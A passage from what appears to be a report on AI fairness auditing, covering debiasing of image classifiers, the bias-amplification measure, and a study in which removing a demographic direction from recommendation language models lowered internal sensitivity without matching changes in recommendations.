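Debiasing reduced the bias in all three classifiers, but most of it remained. The lowest bias after debiasing was 28% below that of the ordinary classifier before debiasing, and accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. The measure, bias amplification, covers only the bias that the classifier adds. If most of the photographs of an activity show women, a classifier that reproduces this skew exactly has a bias amplification of zero.

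A repair to the activations can also improve an internal measure without helping users much. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing a demographic direction from language models that make recommendations lowered their internal sensitivity in all three test conditions, but the differences in their recommendations did not shrink to match. After any repair, an auditor should therefore repeat both the internal tests and the tests on decisions, using examples that the developer did not use to make the repair. If the classifier still exceeds the limit, the organisation should stop using it for that decision.
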